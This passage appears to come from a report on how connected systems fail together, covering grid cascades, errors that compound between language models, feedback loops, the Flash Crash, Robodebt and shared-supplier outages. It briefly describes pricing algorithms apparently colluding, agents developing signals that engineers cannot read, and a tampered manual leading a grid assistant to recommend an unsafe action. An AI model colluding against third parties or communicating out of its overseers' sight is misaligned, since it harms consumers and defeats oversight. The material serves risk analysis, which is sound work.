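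Connectivity loss and blackout size were only loosely correlated. The correlation was 0.477 over all the simulations and 0.210 when the nodes failed at random, as in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues. Many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than 10% led to very large blackouts. In networks of several hundred nodes or more, random failures of ten nodes cut off an average of 20% of demand, while removing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off an average of 72%.

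Hines and colleagues criticised models of single grids, not of interdependent networks, and their simulation also simplifies power flows by using a linear approximation. But their results give good reason not to treat a figure like 61% as a safety limit for any actual grid. Simple models can also understate the danger, because small disturbances in these simulations often did much more damage than one would expect from the loss of connections.

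The assumption that every node depends completely on the other network is also extreme. A hospital with a generator doesn't shut down the moment the mains fail. Havlin and colleagues describe a version of the model in which only some nodes depend on the other network, for instance because some servers have emergency power. With an average of 2.5 links per node, a single network collapses when fewer than 40% of its nodes survive, and two fully dependent networks collapse below about 98%. When 70% of the nodes in one network and 60% in the other are dependent, the threshold is around 75% and the collapse is still sudden. When the shares are 20% and 75%, the threshold is around 61% and the decline is gradual. Backup power therefore protects the sites that have it and, if enough sites have it, also makes the whole system fail gradually, which could give people time to respond.

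In all of these versions, a link between two networks only spreads failures. But grid operators originally connected their networks so that each could help the others in an emergency. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht modelled both effects, using a more elaborate branching process and simulations of artificial networks that resemble connected power grids. A few links to a neighbour made a network's largest cascades less frequent, because the neighbour could absorb some of the excess load. Too many links made large cascades more frequent again, because cascades that began in the neighbour spread more easily and each link added to the total load in the system.

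In the model, each network therefore has a number of links that is best for it. That number isn't best for the networks as a group, because the extra load that comes with the links makes the largest cascades across all of them bigger. Networks with more capacity also cause larger cascades in those with less, so each one has a reason to keep adding capacity. An operator that considers only its own risk could add a link that makes sense for it but leaves the region worse off. The researchers call their analysis heuristic, and a particular utility cannot use it to work out how many links to have.

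According to UCTE's account of the Italian blackout, the country's imports made it vulnerable to a fault in Switzerland, but its connections also helped it recover. Engineers restored the north largely through lines from neighbouring countries, the first of which they reconnected 18 minutes after the collapse. Several attempts to restart Sicily's grid on its own failed, and the island eventually got its power from the mainland.

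In the reforms that followed, the operators reduced the amount of electricity that Italy could import, especially at night, while UCTE recommended that neighbouring operators exchange more data in real time. This combination seems sensible for the power grid, since physical load brought it down and better information might have prevented the failure. It is less reassuring for connected AI systems, because the data they exchange may be wrong.

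### Errors that pass between AI systems

The models above treat a system as either working or failed. They don't fit well when one system accepts another's wrong output, because all the systems keep running and the error may grow a little at each step.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on how failures spread. The language model GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article repeatedly, in a different style each time, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions using the latest version, and GPT-4 marked the answers. About 96% were correct at the start and fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite.

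If the loss was steady, each rewrite preserved about 94% of the correct answers that the previous version allowed. Someone testing a single rewrite might well have found that acceptable. But the losses compound, so testing one rewrite would not reveal the total damage unless the tester also knew how many rewrites there would be.

GPT-3.5 was already well out of date when the report appeared in February 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The set-up also made errors likely. The model had to write in a new style, which can lead a model to leave things out, and a missing fact lowers the score just as a false one does. Each rewrite also started from the previous version, without access to the original article. Access to the original would give a system a chance to correct earlier mistakes, and providing it is probably the simplest precaution for an operator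 that lets one model summarise another's output.

Errors in such a chain can compound, and if every model has the same bias, a longer chain makes the result worse. Hammond and colleagues mention a very similar experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in which repeated transmission reinforced gender stereotypes.

In the hypothetical city, messages between agents are more likely to be distorted along the way than a software call that passes only a percentage. The percentage might be wrong, but it would arrive as it was sent. For example, the hospital's agent might write that the hospital will be full tonight if one of its wards stays closed. The utility's agent summarises the message for the engineer on duty and leaves out the condition about the ward. The welfare department's agent reads the summary and tells caseworkers that the hospital is full, so they advise people with medical equipment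 at home to go elsewhere. By then the ward may have reopened. Hammond and colleagues point out that instructions can also be distorted, when one agent delegates a task to another and the goal changes slightly on the way.

A human in the chain may not catch the error. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident reports and notes about the network. Someone has tampered with one of these sources, though an outdated manual could have a similar effect. The assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and a tired employee under time pressure accepts it. The action shifts load and puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools reuse the same faulty information, which makes the problem harder to contain. Each step is plausible enough. Thapa and colleagues add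 that a map of physical dependencies would not show all the paths a failure like this could take, because some run through data and software.

Hammond and colleagues expect networks to become larger, faster and more densely connected as AI systems take over from people. In the branching model, denser connections would raise n. Faster connections could raise q, since people would have less time to catch a mistake before the next system acted on it. Both effects are forecasts, and a well-designed automatic check might lower q by catching some errors faster than a person could.

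Such a check needs a source that the error has not already reached. An engineer who doubts the hospital's forecast of 97% might compare it with the welfare department's estimate of how busy the hospital is. If that estimate is based on the hospital's forecast, the two will match, and the engineer will approve the cut.

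## How systems that each work correctly can go wrong together

Connected systems can cause harm even when each does what its maker promised, as the city's hourly changes to its list of power cuts showed. This differs from a cascade, which starts when something breaks.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aircraft and whole engines, and looks at components only as parts of them. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explains why in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011). He argues that engineers can usually predict a system's behaviour from the behaviour of its components. That is good enough for a music player, but a safety property has to hold all the time. When a safety property fails, investigators generally find that components interacted in a way nobody expected.

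Rushby (2007) traces these surprises to two sources. The first is that components sometimes affect each other along a path nobody had considered. *Accidental Systems*, a talk about medical devices, gives the example of an X-ray that cannot reach the operating theatre because payroll data has clogged the network. The payroll and imaging programs do unrelated jobs, and each could pass every test its supplier runs, but they share a network.

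In other cases the path between systems is known, but something unexpected comes along it. Rushby's example, which did not involve AI, is a test flight of an experimental F-16 fighter whose digital flight controls had several parallel channels. No hardware failed, but the channels were not synchronised and the sensors were noisy, so each channel registered the others as failed. The designers had not anticipated two channels failing at once, so the analogue backup did not take over. The pilot flew home on a single digital channel, which the aircraft was never meant to do.

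Rushby uses the term "accidental systems" for those that people create by connecting separately designed things without designing the whole, and he was worried about them in hospitals. For example, a blood-pressure reading may need correcting for the height of the patient's bed, so it makes sense to connect the blood-pressure sensor to the bed. But the low-blood-pressure alarm then depends on the bed's height sensor, which becomes as critical as the alarm, whether or not its maker built it to that standard. This is an illustration rather than a reported incident. Rushby expected connections between medical devices to do more good than harm at first, and accidents to follow once hospitals had made the easy gains.

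Testing can also miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* describes a design in which engineers verify every property they asked for, but the system fails on one they never thought of. In the city, the hospital requires an accurate forecast and the utility requires the cuts to cover the shortage. Neither requires the list to stay the same long enough for someone on home oxygen to charge a spare battery, although a test for that would have found the problem in an evening.

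No one can test every combination of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, even without counting differences in timing. A 2024 version of *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components*, safety guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, warns that components can meet their own requirements and still produce unsafe behaviour together. It tells developers to provide confidence that they have dealt with this risk, but the only text under the heading for how to demonstrate it is "To be determined".

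### A loop with no faulty part

Suppose a utility publishes a new electricity price every few minutes. Many homes have a controller that runs the heat pump and the car charger less when the price is above normal and more when it is below. Demand then affects the next price. If each controller adds 0.002 to the total response, the price behaves like this:

gain = 0.002 × number of homes

next deviation from the normal price = −gain × present deviation

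The minus sign is there because a high price makes homes cut back, which pushes the next price below normal. A disturbance of 10 then develops as follows:

| Homes | Gain | Deviation from the normal price, period by period |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 |

The disturbance dies out with 100 homes but grows with 600, although no controller is faulty. The limit is 500 homes, where the gain is exactly 1. The controllers are identical, so testing any one of them alone would not reveal the problem. Testing a whole fleet might not help either. If three companies each have 200 homes, each will measure a gain of 0.4 and conclude that its product is stable, but all three fleets respond to the same price, so their combined gain is 1.2.

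In reality, the swings would stop growing once the homes had nothing left to switch off. Demand would then jump back and forth between two extremes.

Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that in 2011 drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed the listing, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Multiplied together, these factors raised the price by roughly 27% with every round. It is ordinary for a seller to undercut a rival slightly, or to charge a premium if it has better reviews.

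### What control engineering can do about it

An engineer might reply that none of this is new. Control engineers have calculated gains and delays for generations, and a gain of 1.2 has well-known remedies. The companies could halve each controller's response, which brings the gain down to 0.6. Or the controllers could respond to the average of the last two prices:

next deviation = −gain × (present deviation + previous deviation) / 2

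In this version, a disturbance dies out as long as the gain is below 2, so the limit rises from 500 homes to 1,000. With 600 homes, a disturbance of 10 is followed by −6, −2.4, 5.0 and −1.6, so it shrinks, though unevenly.

The objection is right about much existing infrastructure. Power stations across Europe all respond to a shared signal, the frequency of the grid, and this works because grid rules prescribe how strongly they respond. But a German case that involved no AI shows that such a rule can become dangerous as the grid changes. Germany once required small solar installations to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which was harmless while there were few of them. By about 2011 there were so many that, if they all switched off together as the rule required, the European grid could have lost more power than it held in reserve for sudden losses. Engineers noticed in time,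 and the government ordered changes to several hundred thousand installations.

Rushby describes further methods used in aviation, along with their limits. Partitioning lets programs share a computer or a network but affect each other only through channels the designers have allowed. It removes unexpected channels but can't establish that what passes through the permitted ones is correct. A monitor is a very simple component that checks one safety property and shuts down the main system if that property fails. Systems with several layers of backup often cope better when a component shuts down cleanly than when it keeps running and misbehaves.

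Engineers can try to prove that two components are safe together. They show that component A satisfies property p if component B satisfies property q, and that B satisfies q if A satisfies p. Under certain technical conditions, the combined system then satisfies both. But the designers of A and B often worked without knowing about each other, so their assumptions would match only by luck.

Software can help find the missing assumptions. Rushby analysed a common safety device in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. He found a case in which both processors are healthy, but a faulty distributor sends them two different wrong inputs that happen to produce the same wrong answer. Because the answers match, the device passes the wrong answer on. Comparing the inputs as well fixes the problem.

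This works only if someone knows how many parts the loop has, how strongly each responds and after what delay. The parts must also keep behaving as they did when the engineers measured them, and someone must have the authority to change them. These conditions held in Germany, and they could hold in the city too if the hospital and the utility compared their drawings. The list would stop changing every hour if the hospital lost its exemption from power cuts only when its forecast fell below 90%, instead of 95%.

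AI tools make the conditions harder to meet. A forecasting tool comes with an average error, which doesn't limit how wrong it can be on a particular night. Its supplier can retrain it and change how strongly it reacts, without changing anything the receiving system can detect. If two agents negotiate in free text, there is no obvious number to use as the gain.

### When the parts have goals

Agents pursue goals, so Hammond and colleagues classify their joint failures by whether the goals agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

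Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to work together despite having the same goal. In one experiment, two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Each convention works well when everyone follows it, but the trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The conventions were deliberately chosen to be incompatible and the model is old, so these results don't predict how often deployed systems would fail. Still, an ambulance service could face the same problem if it connected two regions' dispatch agents that follow different priority rules.

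Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as agents with different goals reaching an outcome that could have been better for one of them at no cost to the others. For example, the purchasing agents of two hospitals might each order as much generator fuel as they can before a storm. The faster agent secures more than its hospital can store, and the other hospital gets none. Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

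Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms a third party. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets that were not monopolies. Hammond and colleagues believe this strongly suggests that the algorithms adapted their pricing to collude. This is a real case involving software that learns, but higher margins are only indirect evidence of how the software arrived at them. A utility that buys electricity through automated markets could pay higher prices because of similar collusion.

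The price loop and the changing list of power cuts do not fit neatly into any of these three kinds of failure, because a simple controller or forecasting tool hardly has a goal that could match or conflict with another system's. Hammond and colleagues cover feedback loops separately, as one of seven factors that can cause these failures.

### The grid of the future and the Flash Crash

In December 2025 Darius and colleagues published several hypothetical scenarios of how AI agents might go wrong together in a smart grid, where homes, power companies and grid operators all use agents to trade and manage electricity. They extrapolated from research on markets and on groups of agents, and did not report any case of a grid failing this way.

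One scenario involves herding. A favourable weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity, and the price rises slightly. Other programs buy because the price is rising, industry news sites report the trend, and programs that read the news buy more. The price no longer reflects the cost of generation, until a shock brings it down. According to the study, short phases of imitation could be enough to cause this, even if traders' software doesn't follow prices blindly forever.

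In the tacit collusion scenario, one company's bidding program tries a slightly higher price. A competitor's program learns that it earns more by following than by undercutting, and the first program learns that the increase raised profits. Prices climb without any agreement between the companies. Simulations offer some support for this. Darius and colleagues cite a model of competing charging stations for electric cars that scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, which they interpret as a moderate level.

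In the study's most elaborate scenario, agents that learn together develop their own signals. Such signals may be very efficient. In one simulation that the study cites, agents that learned when to communicate sent 30 to 40% fewer messages and kept the voltage at least as stable. But if engineers cannot read the signals, they may not notice when a small disturbance or an attacker corrupts them. In the scenario, the agents then stop coordinating, which leads to a blackout.

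Each stage of this scenario is conceivable and has some research behind it, but the study gives no probability for the whole chain. If each of the roughly six transitions had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance of happening, and some of the transitions look much less likely than 80%.

The closest real case to the herding scenario comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on this "Flash Crash" in September 2010. Its account begins with an investment firm's plan to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program was set to sell at 9%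 of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading pushed up the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. Then the exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

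If this account is right, the selling program followed its instructions exactly. Whoever wrote the rule presumably assumed that high volume meant plenty of buyers, which is usually true. But the exchange operator, CME Group, objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and only a small part of the trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but whether his orders contributed much to the crash is still disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found from transaction records that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This is consistent with systems failing together without any of them malfunctioning, but it does not establish what started the crash.

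The selling program used a fixed rule, so the crash is evidence about fast automation rather than about AI. It may also make the remedy look easier than it would be on a power grid. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds to let traders reconsider, but a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously.

### The travelling label and Robodebt

Darius and colleagues imagine a future welfare system in which citizens use AI agents to submit claims and agencies use them to check those claims. One agency's agent labels a woman "high risk" from her postcode and similar data. The employment service receives the label without the reasoning behind it and treats it as a fact, like her age. The tax authority's agent, which learned from similar data, reaches the same conclusion, and the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

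The label's effects then reinforce it. Officials check people like her more often, so they find more errors among them, which appears to justify the checks. Some of those affected stop applying, and the system counts the drop in applications as a drop in need. Nobody designed a social score, but the label now affects how each office treats her.

Darius and colleagues say that this is a prospective scenario and that, as far as they know, nobody has deployed such multi-agent systems in welfare. Its beginning draws on SyRI, a real Dutch system that looked for signs of welfare and tax fraud using data such as place of residence, household size and benefits. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its risk reports to other agencies, and did not tell the people concerned. The later stages are extrapolation, and in many countries the law restricts the sharing they would require.

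Australia's Robodebt scheme did a lot of damage through a far simpler connection. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match and the person had not supplied payslips, it often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. He reports everything honestly.

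13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 for the year

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The calculation assigns him A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefit, although he earned nothing in them. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a made-up rate, for simplicity), he appears to owe A$500 per fortnight, or A$6,500 in total.

The tax record is correct, and so are the man's reports and the arithmetic. The error is treating an annual total as evidence of income in a particular fortnight, which makes sense only for people whose income never changes. Many recipients could disprove a debt only by finding payslips that were several years old. The government eventually gave up more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts claimed from over 400,000 people.

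Robodebt was simple automation and used no AI. It was also not quite the innocent surprise that Rushby describes. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not fit the law, as a royal commission documented in its 2023 report. The case is therefore better evidence of the harm a bad link between two sound sets of records can do than of how hard such links are to foresee. A joint test with a few hundred real work histories would very probably have exposed the error, but people who had already disregarded their lawyers might have disregarded the test too.

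### Experiments and expert opinion

Interacting language-model agents are too new to have much of a record in public services, so most of the evidence about them comes from experiments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." It covers agents within a single organisation, such as a personnel agent that must coordinate with others for computer access and payroll. Even there, it predicts conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors when they are supposed to check them. The report attributes most present risks to agents' limited abilities rather than to deception.

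Some experiments from 2025 support the worry about conformity. Erisken and colleagues put moral questions to language models individually and in groups. As Darius and colleagues summarise the results, a group's answers could not be predicted by combining those of its members. The models also showed signs of peer pressure, shifting towards each other's answers. If a hospital asks three agents for a second opinion and they can read each other's answers, it may therefore get something closer to one opinion than three.

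Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired language-model agents at random and had each pick a name from a list, rewarding them if both picked the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, but the whole group settled on one name. The group often favoured a particular name even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, which is a clear example of a bias that tests of single agents would miss. The researchers also found that a sufficiently large minority of agents that stuck to another name could win over everyone else. However, choosing names is very different from running a utility, and this game rewarded agents for agreeing.

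Preventing agents from communicating does not always make them safer. Darius and colleagues describe a simulation by Altmann and colleagues in which two simple agents that could not communicate had to collect objects. In one task, the agents followed each other when they should have split up. In another, they blocked each other in a narrow passage.

Experts do not rank such failures among their top concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 types of risk in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's reasoning and can revise their ratings over several rounds. The five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Multi-agent risk was not among them, nor was it among the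 five risks that participants most often named in their top three concerns.

The specialists gave all 24 risks, including the lower-ranked ones, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or losses of over US$100 billion, even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures are averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies. The categories also overlap. If several agents jointly caused a blackout after an attacker misled one of them, a specialist could reasonably count it as a cyberattack.

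## How separate systems fail at once because they share a supplier

Suppose the hospital and the utility in the hypothetical city get tired of the list that changes every hour and cut every link between their two tools. Neither tool can now disrupt the other. But both run in the same cloud company's data centre, and one evening that data centre loses its network connection. The hospital loses its bed forecast and the utility loses its load forecast at the same moment, although neither failure caused the other.

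This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing. Cutting a connection can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help here because the relevant connections are between each operator and the supplier, and neither tool works without them.

### What two operators may share

| Shared dependency | A fault that would reach both operators | What their staff would notice |
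|---|---|---|
| Foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many products rely | A new version misreads a common abbreviation | Perhaps nothing, because both tools still produce fluent text |
| Cloud region, a group of data centres in one area | The region loses its network | Both tools stop responding |
| Security product | It crashes the computers it protects | Screens go blank |
| Data source | A weather service forecasts a mild night, and it freezes | Two plausible forecasts, both too low |
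| Software update | A shared library starts to treat missing values as zero | A crash, or a small shift in the results |

If a utility and a hospital rely on the same weather forecast and it fails to predict a cold night, both will plan badly for that night. The utility will underestimate how much electricity people will use for heating, and the hospital will underestimate how many patients will arrive, so the power will run short when the hospital is least prepared.

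Thapa and colleagues include still more in the AI supply chain, such as the labelling of training data, the documents a model searches and the hardware it runs on. A hospital can list its own suppliers fairly easily, but it may not know what those suppliers depend on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on British finance, argues that a single firm cannot see such a shared dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern across sectors, because a small number of models now underpin products in healthcare, finance and education.

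### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a shared dependency matters. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, they divide a component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that also hit the other components, and the rest is random. If each of two systems fails with probability p, then:

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

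Say each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day (p = 0.01). If their failures are independent, β is zero and both fail with probability 0.0001, or about once in 27 years. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the sum is different:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The two systems now fail together about eleven times as often, or once every two and a half years. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared cause.

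In the same model, adding a backup may provide little extra protection. If failures were independent, a third system would reduce the chance of losing everything from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If the third system has the same dependency as the other two, the chance falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Even a fairly unreliable backup would help more if it depended on something else.

The formula is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* points out that it assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, whereas a real fault may spare some. Engineers also have to decide which components belong in the group. A report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes the components in such groups as usually similar in respects such as purpose, manufacturer and maintenance, and warns that uncertain modelling can lead to an overestimate. Engineers can estimate β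 for pumps and valves from long records of failures. Few operators have comparable records for AI tools, so the tenth used here is only an illustration.

### Three outages

The best-known recent examples were not AI failures. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The update made the program try to read a 21st input value when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

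In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals from the outside. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every three hours to watch for ransomware, and they also checked the access points through which other software requests patient records. They counted a network as down if the number of addresses that responded differed from its two-week norm by at least two standard deviations, and an access point as down if it did not respond.

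By these measures, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions right after the update. The access points had 128 outages that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. In the address scans, about 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than two days. The researchers identified 1,098 services that had gone down and judged that 239 of these services, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical scans, directly concerned patients.

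The study covers only hospitals that use records software from Epic, and the researchers did not confirm the outages with staff. A few hospitals would probably have crossed the threshold on an ordinary day too. The scans can miss services in the cloud or behind a firewall, and they do not show whether any patient was harmed.

In February 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare disrupted payments to many American hospitals. Change passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. Criminals got in through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, and the company's owner, UnitedHealth, took the systems offline to contain the attack. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but many hospitals depended on Change to get paid and had no quick alternative. In a survey by the American Hospital Association the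 following month, 94% of nearly 1,000 hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. These percentages may be too high, because the association was lobbying for relief at the time and the hospitals chose whether to respond.

Customers can also reach AI models through intermediaries. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied how much 38 language models differ and accessed 29 of them through a single service, OpenRouter. A hospital that bought its main and backup models through one service could lose both at once if that service failed.

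In October 2025, two copies of an automated program in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region were updating the network addresses of a database service called DynamoDB. According to Amazon, a slow copy overwrote the current settings with old ones, and a clean-up step then deleted the old ones, which left the service with no address. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed. This was a cascade within Amazon, but a common-cause failure for customers with no links to each other. The outage reached the British tax authority's website. The database was back in about three hours, but some other services took until the afternoon.

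AI systems can depend on a shared supplier in the same way as other software. A hosted language model can go offline with its cloud region, and its supplier can change it for every customer on the same day. The harm is not the same size, though, because losing a bed forecast is a much smaller problem for a hospital than losing its records.

A faulty model could also be harder to find than CrowdStrike's mistake, but easier to fix. People notice a computer that keeps crashing, but a model that starts to misjudge one kind of referral letter might go unnoticed for weeks. Once the fault is found, the supplier of a hosted model can restore the previous version centrally, without anyone visiting 8.5 million machines.

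### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An operator could buy its backup model from another company. How much this helps depends on how often the two models get the same questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. These figures show how often wrong answers match, not how often two models fail together. As with Rushby's paired processors, a check that compares the two answers will not catch a matching error.

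Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to all of them.

Some of the agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions, because two models that both fail on hard questions will have overlapping errors even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of data and adjusted for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the earlier study, so this partly corrects his own result.

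The correction can hide real similarity between models, as Jo and his co-authors show. It infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When they applied it only to OpenAI's models, it attributed the models' shared errors to hard questions, and the models looked independent. In the larger set, models clustered by developer, so the researchers concluded that some real similarity remained.

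For a hospital with a backup model, whether both models make the same errors matters more than why they do. If both misread the same referral letter, the backup hasn't protected the patient, even if the letter was difficult. The reason still affects the remedy, because adding a third supplier won't help with letters that are hard for every model.

Tieman and Markou tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and scored how often pairs of models made matching errors, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how much one model's answers to open-ended questions helped a compression program shrink another's, as a sign of how similarly the two write. The error score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Picking models that write differently might therefore roughly halve the matching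 errors above chance, but the study did not test whether a system built from such models works better. Its estimate of chance also allows for tempting wrong answers but not for some questions being harder than others, so difficulty may again explain part of the excess.

A common way to combine models is to take a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

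Votes among forecasts have a similar problem. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as good as that of this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand equivalent to less than 1.5. Using different companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event leads every forecaster to be wrong, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

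People working separately also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two of the 48 programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error of drawing the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them.

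Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for single programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two decent programs can outvote it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was less than 30%.

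### The case for a shared supplier

A large supplier can afford engineers on call all night and may simply fail less often. Suppose two operators can each use a small supplier that fails on 1% of days, independently of the other, or share a large one that fails on 0.1% of days:

| | Days with one operator down | Days with both down |
|---|---|---|
| Two small suppliers | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| One large supplier | 0% | 0.1% |

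Sharing a supplier cuts each operator's outages by nine tenths but makes simultaneous outages ten times as common. On these figures, separate suppliers are better only if losing both operators at once is more than 22 times as bad as losing one. That seems unlikely for two office tools, but it is easier to imagine for the only two hospitals in a city, which rely on each other to take patients when one is in trouble. The tenfold difference in reliability is an assumption, and an operator would need to check it against a supplier's actual record before relying on it.

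Similar models can also be worth using because they are more accurate. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank job applicants. The employers hired best when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike. However, applicants whom every model ranked low lost out. With 20 employers each interviewing a quarter of the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, although some of them may have been unsuitable. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% would have got none. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that using a single algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely, and warns against analogies with single-crop farming. It covers decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so it doesn't settle what to do about outages.

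Large suppliers can also fix security holes for everyone at once. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many NHS computers still lacked it. Automatic updates would have installed the fix, but an automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed the hospitals' computers in 2024. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages, so that a bad one should reach only some customers before anyone notices, though this means the others wait a little longer for protection.

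## How connections let in attackers and uninvited agents

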